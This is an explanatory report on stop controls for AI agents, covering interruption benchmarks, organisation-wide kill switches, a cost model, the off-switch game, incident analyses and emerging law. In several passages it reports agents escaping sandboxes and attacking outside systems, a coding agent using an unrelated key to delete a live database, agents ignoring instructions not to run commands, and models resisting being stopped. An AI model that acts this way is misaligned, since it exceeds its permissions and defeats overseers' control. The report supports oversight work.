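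These results show that agents do use corrections, but not how much the interruption reduced their success. An agent that fails after a correction might also have failed with the right instructions from the start. To measure the effect of the interruption, researchers would need to compare these runs with runs in which the agent had the complete request from the beginning. The models also date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

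When agents succeeded, they usually did so within about ten actions of the message. On tasks that a model completed both with and without the message, all six models took fewer actions on average with it. They generally seem to have built on their earlier work instead of starting over. Interruptions rarely ruined a run that would otherwise have succeeded. In the addition scenario, this happened between one and five times per model.

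An agent may use outdated information when it resumes. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The old starting point stayed in the map's form, and the agent reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated before answering. The same problem could arise after a takeover if the dispatcher edits a delivery address and the agent continues with the old one. The harness should therefore make the agent look at the page again when it resumes.

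Zou and colleagues also tried sending up to three messages per task, each with some of the information the agent needed. Opus succeeded in 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 35 tasks with two messages and 34 with three. The researchers treat this drop as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but a difference of one task could easily be chance.

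Voice agents have the extra problem that people interrupt them without meaning to stop them. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 versions of voice models on 428 interruptions in artificial customer-service calls. Each call followed a fixed procedure, such as checking the caller's identity before changing an account. The interruptions included callers correcting themselves, losing patience, objecting, changing the subject, adding a detail or just saying "mm-hm".

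Another AI model judged each response against two to four requirements, such as accepting a correction and continuing at the right step. A response passed only if it met all of them. Pass rates ranged from 40% to 70%. The models best at moving the task forward weren't necessarily the best at recovering. One version of OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 had the highest score for progress but passed only 62% of the recovery tests, while a version of Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 70%.

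Responding correctly to "mm-hm" was surprisingly difficult for the models. The agent should carry on from the exact word where it broke off. OpenAI's models did this 7–31% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models 62–68%. Google's newer Gemini 3 models did it only 13–32% of the time, so newer models don't automatically handle interruptions better. Salimi and colleagues think this behaviour isn't inherently hard and that developers have trained models too little for it.

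Both benchmarks measure what happens after a pause or correction, when the user still wants the job done, so neither tests a real stop. Zou and colleagues never told an agent to abandon its task, and neither team measured how many actions took effect before the agent reacted.

### Why a typed "stop" is weaker than a button

A dispatcher can also type "stop" into the chat, and this will often work. But unless the harness treats the word specially, the model receives it as ordinary text the next time the harness calls the model, which may be after a long tool call has finished. The model then has to interpret the message, since "Stop, that's the wrong depot" could mean that the agent should abandon the booking or only change the address. Helper agents may never receive the message, and a program that the agent started earlier may keep running after the model has replied that it has stopped.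 According to Perez, AI models in controlled tests have not always complied with attempts to stop them.

A stop enforced by the harness doesn't depend on the model reading an instruction to stop or cooperating with it. The harness stops calling the model and stops running its tool calls. Perez argues for controls of this kind, including permissions that limit what an agent can do before anyone needs to stop it. The code that enforces the stop should also be kept where the agent has no permission to change it.

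Products could make typed stops more reliable by having the harness check each message before the model sees it. If the whole message is "stop", the harness could treat it as a press of the stop button. A mistake would usually do little harm, because the user could resume the run. The harness can't always distinguish a stop from a correction in longer messages, but it could pause the agent while the model interprets the message.

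### Stops for a whole organisation

In November 2026, two companies announced stop controls that work across many agents at once. OpenAI built Control Room for its own research, where it trains and tests models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Each research job gets an identification number, which it sends with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a person or an automatic monitor orders a stop, the software refuses all further requests with that number, whichever model the job uses. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI put the stop there instead of in each job's own code because many different researchers write and change that code, while requests for model output pass through a small number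 of central systems.

The 35-second delay is a maximum. It comes from a cache, a store of recent answers that saves the system from checking every request afresh, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Someone using an ordinary stop button would find 35 seconds a long wait, since the median turn in SWE-chat lasted only about 20 seconds.

If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output for the jobs it covers. This keeps agents from running unsupervised, but it also means one technical fault can interrupt a lot of research, including jobs at a point where an abrupt halt does damage.

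Control Room cuts off only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's own program may keep running without new model output. If the model has already output an instruction to send a hundred emails, the program could still send them. Control Room also doesn't undo anything an agent has done. CIOL adds that Control Room doesn't cover people using ChatGPT, because OpenAI already had other ways to take its public models offline.

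An incident in September 2026 shows that the speed of the stop mechanism may matter less than the decision to use it. An OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm about 12 minutes later, and a person acknowledged it within another three. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alarm, because it hadn't stopped automatically and staff were confused about whether it should have. Control Room could have carried out a stop order quickly, but a person or an automated system would still have had to give it. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* points out that OpenAI's announcement doesn't explicitly connect the new system to this delay.

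Detecting trouble also takes a lot of computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much as the model activity it was checking.

The security company CrowdStrike sells businesses an AI Kill Switch, which lets an authorised administrator stop an agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. The system records each action. Cutting network access goes further than Control Room does, because it can also block a program that no longer needs the model.

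CrowdStrike advertises that customers can terminate an agent "where it runs", but at launch the stop worked only at a gateway, a central point through which a company routes its AI traffic. CrowdStrike promised a version for the computers themselves "soon". EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) describes the available feature as blocking an agent's access to its model, with controls for cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers still to come.

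In another announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) warns that tools that monitor only the network can't detect an agent whose model runs on the same computer. The gateway stop presumably wouldn't work on such an agent either, because the agent sends no model requests through the gateway.

A kill switch also doesn't solve the problem of noticing that something is wrong. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga sells security products too, but the September incident at OpenAI supports the point about timing.

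Some products can stop one agent without stopping the rest, an option that certain platforms in the *2025 AI Agent Index* lacked. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists one such product from JetStream Security and another from Straiker that can also revoke an agent's access to particular tools and data. With a control like Straiker's, the furniture maker could block the freight agent's payments but let it keep reading the booking system to check whether the deposit had gone through.

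## In which situations is a stop control worth most?

A stop control is worth most on long runs where the agent often goes visibly wrong and would do serious damage that no other control would catch. It is worth least when a person has to approve the result anyway, or when the agent does damage faster than anyone can react.

### A rough calculation

A simple formula shows why. The formula and its numbers are an invented illustration and come from no published study.

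value of a stop control per run = (chance the agent goes wrong × chance the user notices × chance the stop lands in time × harm avoided) − cost of needless stops

Each chance assumes that the event before it has happened, so the second is the chance that the user notices a mistake the agent has made. The expected loss from needless stops is the chance that a run is sound, times the chance that the user stops it anyway, times the loss from stopping it.

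Suppose an agent plans how to load trucks, and a dispatcher has to approve each plan before anyone moves a pallet. If she spots a mistake while the agent is still working, stopping the agent saves her about a minute and a half of waiting, worth €1. Without a stop button, she would wait for the agent to finish and then reject the plan.

A second agent does a 40-minute coding job. The developer can restore the old code from a saved version, so a bad run wastes about half an hour of her time in waiting and checking, worth €20.

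A third agent pays suppliers within seconds. One payment in a hundred goes to the wrong account, and the company loses €5,000 each time.

| | Loading plan with sign-off | 40-minute coding job | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the agent goes wrong | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| Chance the user notices | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance the stop lands in time | 90% | 80% | 1% |
| Harm avoided | €1 | €20 | €5,000 |
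| Chance the user stops a sound run | 2% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Cost of a needless stop | €1 | €3 | €10 |
| **Value of the stop per 100 runs** | **€2.70** | **€219** | **€24** |

The chance of noticing an error is the same in all three columns, and roughly matches the rate in the experiments where people noticed between two fifths and two thirds of an agent's errors.

A mistake by the payment agent costs 250 times as much as one by the coding agent, but the payment agent's stop button saves much less money. Without a stop button, wrong payments would cost the company €5,000 per hundred runs, and the button saves €25 of that. Failed coding runs would cost €600 per hundred runs, and the button saves €240.

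The ranking of these two agents could easily change. If the stop took effect in time for 9% of the noticed wrong payments instead of 1%, the two buttons would be worth about the same.

The stop button on the loading agent is worth almost nothing. Respondents in SAP's experiment probably pictured a similar agent, so their weak preference for a stop button may have been reasonable for that product.

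### Displays, approvals and speed

A stop control is worth more if the display helps people notice mistakes. If the developer notices 70% of bad runs instead of 50%, her stop button is worth €315 per hundred runs instead of €219. The same improvement adds only €10 for the payment agent, because the money has usually gone by the time anyone notices the mistake.

The display and the button therefore make each other more valuable, but only if the display improves detection. The new display in the third Magentic-UI study didn't improve it.

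Prior approval makes a stop button worth less. If the loading agent sent its plans straight to the warehouse without sign-off, and a bad plan cost €400 in reloading and late deliveries, the stop button would be worth about €1,800 per hundred runs. Sign-off removes nearly all of that value because it gives the dispatcher a second chance to catch the same mistakes.

This assumes she reads the plan at sign-off. If she approved half of the bad plans she would have noticed during the run, the button would still be worth about €900. That figure is probably too high, because someone who skims the finished plan is unlikely to have watched closely while the agent made it.

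It is hard to make people react faster, but a company can delay the harm, for example by holding every payment for ten minutes, which most suppliers wouldn't mind. If this raised the chance of a timely stop from 1% to 80%, the payment agent's stop button would be worth about €2,000 per hundred runs instead of €24.

A stop control is also worth more when the warning comes earlier. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori of agents that drift into a violation through several small steps. A simple monitor detected about 95% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That could be enough time for a person to intervene if each step takes a minute, but not if each takes a second.

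### How suspicious should someone be before pressing stop?

A person rarely knows for sure that a run has gone wrong. Assuming the stop would land in time, it is worth pressing when the expected harm avoided is greater than the expected cost of a needless stop, which means when:

chance the run is bad > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + harm avoided)

For the coding job, the threshold is 3 ÷ 23, or 13%. The developer should stop the agent if she sees more than a 13% chance that it is going wrong, even if she thinks it is probably doing fine. The threshold is 0.2% for the payment agent and 50% for the loading plan.

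The less a needless stop costs, the lower the threshold for stopping. If the coding agent could resume exactly where it left off, and a needless pause cost €0.50 instead of €3, the developer should pause it once the chance of trouble reaches 2.4%. A good pause function is therefore useful even to people who never want to abandon a run, because they can check a slight suspicion at little cost.

### The off-switch game

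The formula is closely related to a result in AI safety theory. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. Earlier researchers had pointed out that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan, and it moves first. It can:

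- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human
- switch itself off, which is worth zero
- tell the human about the plan and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot is a freight agent about to book a truck. It estimates an 80% chance that the booking is worth €100 to the dispatcher and a 20% chance that it would cost her €300. Booking at once is worth €20 on average (€80 − €60). If the agent waits and the dispatcher always decides correctly, she allows good bookings and blocks bad ones, so waiting is worth €80 on average. Leaving the off switch enabled is therefore worth €60 more than booking at once.

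That €60 is the 20% chance of a bad booking times the €300 it would cost. The formula for a stop control gives the same answer if the user always notices mistakes, always acts in time and never stops a good run. (If the plan looked bad on average, the robot's alternative to waiting would be to switch itself off. The gain from waiting would then come from the good plans that the human rescues.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never loses by waiting for the human's decision, and gains whenever it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot gains because it learns from the human's decision whether the plan is good. They compare this to a standard theorem that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

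The option to switch a machine off is valuable only to the extent that the person has relevant information the machine lacks. If a freight-booking agent already had enough information to be sure that a booking was good, a dispatcher's decision to allow or stop it would add nothing. But if a customer has just cancelled by phone, the dispatcher may know that an otherwise sensible booking would now waste money.

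A stop control adds no value, however well it works, if the person's decision to press it is unrelated to how good the plan is, as when they press it at random. The robot then never does better by waiting for the person than by acting on its own best guess.

A stop control's value depends heavily on whether the person using it is rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

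In the freight example, if the dispatcher is wrong equally often about good and bad bookings, waiting for her decision is still better for the agent as long as she is wrong less than 43% of the time. If the agent were more confident, say 95% sure the booking is good, she would have to be wrong less than 14% of the time. So as agents improve, the people supervising them have to make better decisions for their veto to stay useful.

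The paper models human error more realistically by assuming that a person mostly makes mistakes when little depends on the decision. The robot again has the least reason to wait when it is certain and the human is unreliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

A robot that is less sure than its evidence justifies has more reason to accept being stopped, but it also does less useful work, so designers can't just make robots as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the loss of useful work was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

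The game also leaves out much of what makes stopping hard in practice. The robot announces its plan and waits, which is closer to an approval prompt than to a stop button. The game has only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning from that source and then deciding for itself.

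### What happened in 1,213 AI incidents

Perez studied how often anything stops an AI system that is causing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez dropped 187 in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

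In 972 of these incidents, or about 80%, nothing interrupted the system before the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop because the child had already been hit.

In the other 241 incidents, institutions did most of the stopping:

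| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting off the system | 34 |
| A technical cutoff in the system itself | 32 |

Perez also asked whether a stop would have been possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible only in principle. Sometimes the technology was missing. More often, someone could technically have stopped the system, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to do it or to make others do it.

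| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 (92%) | 11 |
| Societal | 129 (90%) | 14 |
| Informational | 236 (83%) | 50 |
| Physical | 13 (20%) | 51 |

A better stop button would have done little about most of the economic, societal and informational harms. For example, someone who appears in a deepfake video needs a legal way to make a platform remove the video, because they have no agent to stop.

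The pattern was reversed for highly autonomous systems. In 30 of the 35 incidents involving these systems where a stop was possible but absent, the technology was missing. However, 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, which is too few to conclude much about agents that book freight or pay invoices.

Another weakness of these results is that the two models often disagreed. They agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled their disagreements using rules written in advance. The models also sometimes made the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

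The split between missing authority and missing technology is especially uncertain because Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it. The split also depends on counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Someone who thought the main problem was that software can't reliably screen such content would classify many of these cases as technical.

The biggest problem is that the database is a list of things that went wrong. If a user stops an agent before it does any damage, there is usually nothing to report. Suppose people were four times as likely to report an incident when nothing stopped the agent. Then even if half of all incidents ended in a successful stop, 80% of those in the database would show no stop. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often stop controls fail.

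### A database deleted in nine seconds

Something similar to the invented payment agent example happened on April 24, 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also deleted the backups, and that the deletions took nine seconds in total.

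The agent had been doing a routine task when it ran into a problem with its login details. In *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, Raj quotes the company's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the agent searched for another way in and found an access key in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key for managing web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete stored data. The agent sent one command to the company's cloud provider, which didn't ask for confirmation.

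IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that developers had almost no chance to step in and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

A stop button would have been almost useless here, even though the company's whole business was at stake. Someone would have had to notice the command, understand it and react within nine seconds. Even that might not have been enough, because the deletion was a single request that the provider had already received. A confirmation step, a key that could only manage web addresses, or backups the agent couldn't reach would have been much more useful.

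This account comes almost entirely from Crane, who had reason to blame the tools. IBTimes UK notes that others thought user error could have played a part. But the main point about speed doesn't depend on who was at fault.

A stop is more useful when damage builds up gradually. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work at that speed. If the agent deleted the files at a steady rate, stopping it after 20 seconds would have saved about four fifths of them. Both incidents took less than two minutes, but a person had a realistic chance to limit the damage only in the second.

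Raj also mentions an earlier case in which a Cursor agent deleted files and shut down running programs after the user had told it not to run anything.

### A marked button that nobody pressed

In the 340 incidents where someone could have stopped the system but didn't, a better stop mechanism might not have helped. An escalator accident shows how this can happen even with a simple machine.

Just before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The moving steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. Anyone was allowed to press the marked emergency stop button nearby. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), more than a dozen people passed him and two briefly tried to help, but none pressed it. A transit employee stopped the escalator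 at 5:21, more than 20 minutes after the fall, and McCluskey died ten days later.

News reports disagree about when someone first called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* says a passer-by called the emergency number after about 18 minutes, while Infobae says nobody had contacted the emergency services by the time the employee arrived. Both say the man lay there for many minutes while people walked past.

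We don't know why nobody pressed the button. People may not have realised the escalator was strangling him, or may have thought someone else would deal with it. The two who pulled at him clearly saw that something was wrong, so noticing a problem and thinking of the stop button are separate steps. The formula combines them into one, so its estimates are too optimistic.

In July 2026, the same escalator trapped a second rider. WHDH's *new video shows escalator injury at davis square t station* (2026) reports that the person in front pressed the emergency stop and the rider suffered only a hand injury. By then, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. The campaign may have helped, as may the publicity about McCluskey's death or the luck of having someone close by, but two accidents are too few to tell which mattered.

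The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders approaching an escalator to note where the stop buttons are. A company could similarly have new users stop an AI agent during a harmless practice run, so that they know where the control is and what it does before they need it.

Making a stop button more prominent can also invite misuse. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. For most agents, a needless stop wastes a few minutes and injures nobody, so there is much less reason to hide the button.

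The escalator riders were untrained strangers with no particular duty to act, but trained professionals can also fail to use a stop that their rules require. When a plane comes in to land too fast or too high, its pilots are supposed to abandon the landing and try again. Perez cites Flight Safety Foundation research that found pilots do this in only about 3% of these unstable approaches. The industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

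## What do laws and official guidance require, whatever users prefer?

Hardly any law gives the user of an ordinary business agent a right to a stop button. The EU's AI Act will require a way to stop "high-risk" AI systems, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. The United States has no federal law on stopping AI, and the best-known proposal concerns stopping whole models rather than single tasks. Security agencies in Britain and the United States recommend shutdown controls, but companies don't have to follow the advice.

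### The EU's stop requirement

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the current text. A key or a typed command could therefore replace the button. The provision mentions only halting, so it doesn't require companies to let people resume the run afterwards.

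The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the business that uses it. The provider must build in the means of oversight, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

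The stop control is for the people in charge of oversight, who may not be the ones working with the agent. If a furniture maker put its IT manager in charge of oversight, a dispatcher who works with the agent might have no stop button.

The rest of Article 14's list looks a lot like the features in SAP's experiment. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and interpret its output, which calls for some kind of activity display. The provider must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which is roughly the purpose of an accountability cue. So a provider can't comply just by adding a stop button. But it only has to meet these requirements "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot to its judgement.

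The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed these duties. There are now two starting dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as screening job applicants.
- **August 2, 2028**, for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

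The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Lawmakers said one reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were going to use to show compliance were late.

Systems already on the market on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider could launch a high-risk agent without a stop control in November 2027 and not have to add one until it significantly changes the agent's design. How long the exemption lasts may depend on whether replacing the agent's model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

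### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions cover them, and the high-risk duties apply only to agents classed as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

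Whether an agent belongs to this class depends mainly on its purpose. The Act lists eight areas of use, including education and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks applicants for a driver's job would probably belong, because recruitment is on the list. The dispatcher's freight agent probably wouldn't, even though one wrong booking can cost her company €1,500.

A truck-loading agent like the one on SAP's screens would probably not count as high-risk either. It could still qualify if it were a safety component of a regulated product, but the preamble to the 2026 amendment excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience.

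Having a person supervise an AI agent doesn't exempt it from the high-risk class, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. The guidelines also call for assessing a system made of several AI systems as a whole, so splitting a recruitment agent into harmless-looking parts presumably wouldn't exempt it either.

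General-purpose agents are harder to classify, since one product could both book freight and rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers wrote the Act for systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. They find its approach to oversight ill-suited to agents designed to work largely without people. The European Commission calls its own thinking about agents preliminary.

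Agents outside the high-risk class still face some rules, but these do not require a stop control. Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. Businesses must also take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the 2026 amendment weakened.

### The American proposals

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill called the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

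The bill is aimed at very large companies. It covers a company that sells access to an AI system if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year. Under its rules, a covered company would have to be able to:

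- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

The department could also order a company to take any of these steps after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds don't require any damage, such as when a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or hides its actions from a monitor.

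A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

The announcement *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, however, the department can use this power only after determining that an incident has already occurred, though the incident need not be a catastrophe.

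None of this would give the dispatcher a control for her own agent. The developer or the government would decide when to use the shutdown, and the loss from a wrong truck would be far below $100 million. A government shutdown order could even make things worse for her by cutting off the model while the agent was halfway through changing hauliers. The bill does require the company to notify users where practicable, and the department to consider more gradual measures, including a switch to a backup system.

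The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917. In August, Lieu said on CNBC that Congress needed to pass it this year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page listed it as still in committee late that month. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

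California is at an earlier stage. In the second half of 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order asking experts for recommendations. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, these are to include emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. The request doesn't oblige any company to build a shutoff. In 2024, the state legislature passed a bill, S.B. 1047, that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Newsom vetoed it.

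### Advice from security agencies

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it.

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine. Ending the agent's program may not be enough. The NCSC warns that an organisation may also need to restrict network access and cut the link between the agent and the infrastructure running its model, Gulf News reports. The NCSC's approach is closer to what a business needs than the American bill, because the organisation using the agent holds the control.

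According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC also advises organisations to write down the "red lines" an agent must not cross, and to state in its instructions when it should stop and seek approval. The harness would have to enforce the important limits. In earlier guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC tells organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong. A stop button can't keep people from assuming that somebody else will press it, but deciding this in advance addresses that problem and takes little effort.

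The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published the American guide on October 16. It has ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in "super intelligence" training and evaluation. An executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

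The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that companies using agents can apply the practices too. The agencies focus on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine its operator's limits or oversight.

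In this definition, "instructed" includes instructions from an attacker, so if hidden text in a supplier's note makes an agent leak invoices, the leak isn't a control incident. The user would want to stop the agent just as quickly as if it were.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want organisations to have shutdown policies for when an agent does something unintended, a control fails, or a monitor goes down or someone tampers with it. In the last case, the organisation would have a plan for stopping agents that may be doing nothing wrong, because it could no longer tell whether they were misbehaving.

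After a shutdown, the organisation should preserve as much of the model and its environment as an investigation needs. Before restarting the agents, it should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work.

### Forty instruments, seven binding requirements

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again.

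The three main texts described here have gaps of the same kind:

| | Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | October guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, from December 2027 | Only if Congress passes it | No |
| Who can stop the system | Overseers whom the deployer assigns | The developer, sometimes under a government order | The organisation training or testing it |
| What to preserve | Nothing specified | Model weights and operating data | The model and its surroundings, as an investigation requires |
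| When to restart | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | After checking that the controls work |

Of the three, only the voluntary guide covers restarting. (It came out 12 days after the October 4 version of Perez's paper.)

A suspension in June 2026 shows why coordination and restarting matter. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The company objected that the weakness was narrow and already known, then trained a classifier to block the method. By July 1, Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

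The government used an export-control order because no law specifically covered this kind of stop. An executive order on AI from a week earlier didn't settle who may halt a model. Perez points out that Anthropic restored access in stages, based on evidence, a process that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover. Customers running agents on those models had no part in the decision to halt them or the decision to restore access.

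Perez proposes that companies have a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent. These points could include the model's servers, the harness and the accounts the agent uses. Governments would have emergency powers over the infrastructure, and supervisors and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need to judge whether a stop is justified. Perez also wants safeguards for when the stop fails, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

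### Should the law require a stop control?

The main argument for a requirement is that buyers will pay too little for a control that mostly protects other people. In an invented example, a reliable stop control costs a freight broker €30,000 a year. It saves the broker €10,000 in bad bookings and drivers and customers €50,000. The broker won't buy it, although the three groups combined would be €30,000 better off.

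Buyers may also undervalue protection they rarely need. If an agent goes badly wrong once in 10,000 runs, a company that tries it for 100 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem before it buys.

Laws have long required stopping mechanisms for reasons like these. Perez notes that Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes in 1893. Passengers depend on a train's brakes but have no say in which ones the railroad buys.

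SAP's result is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. Respondents bore none of the consequences, so we wouldn't expect them to put much weight on a driver's safety. But they may have seen little use for the button. The *2025 AI Agent Index* also found that the market already supplies many stop controls.

Another way to make a company care about harm to others is to make it pay for that harm. If the broker had to compensate drivers and customers, it would want a stop button even if no rule required one. Liability works less well when nobody can trace the damage to a particular agent, or when the company can't afford to pay.

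Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people often can't do the job that oversight rules give them. The rules then lend legitimacy to faulty systems and let agencies and vendors avoid blame by pointing to the person in charge. Green would rather make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

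This objection applies well to agents. People overseeing agents miss many errors, so a company could meet a requirement that only called for a stop button and still catch few mistakes. When a mistake got through, the company could blame the dispatcher for not pressing stop. Article 14 partly answers the objection, because it also requires that overseers be able to understand and monitor the system. A company would have to test whether they can.

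Anthropic objects to rules that prescribe how people and agents interact, such as a requirement that people approve every action. It argues that such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its own trial, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports this argument.

The argument is much weaker against a stop control, because an approval rule takes the user's time on every action, while a stop button requires nothing of her until she presses it. And in the June dispute, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair legal process.

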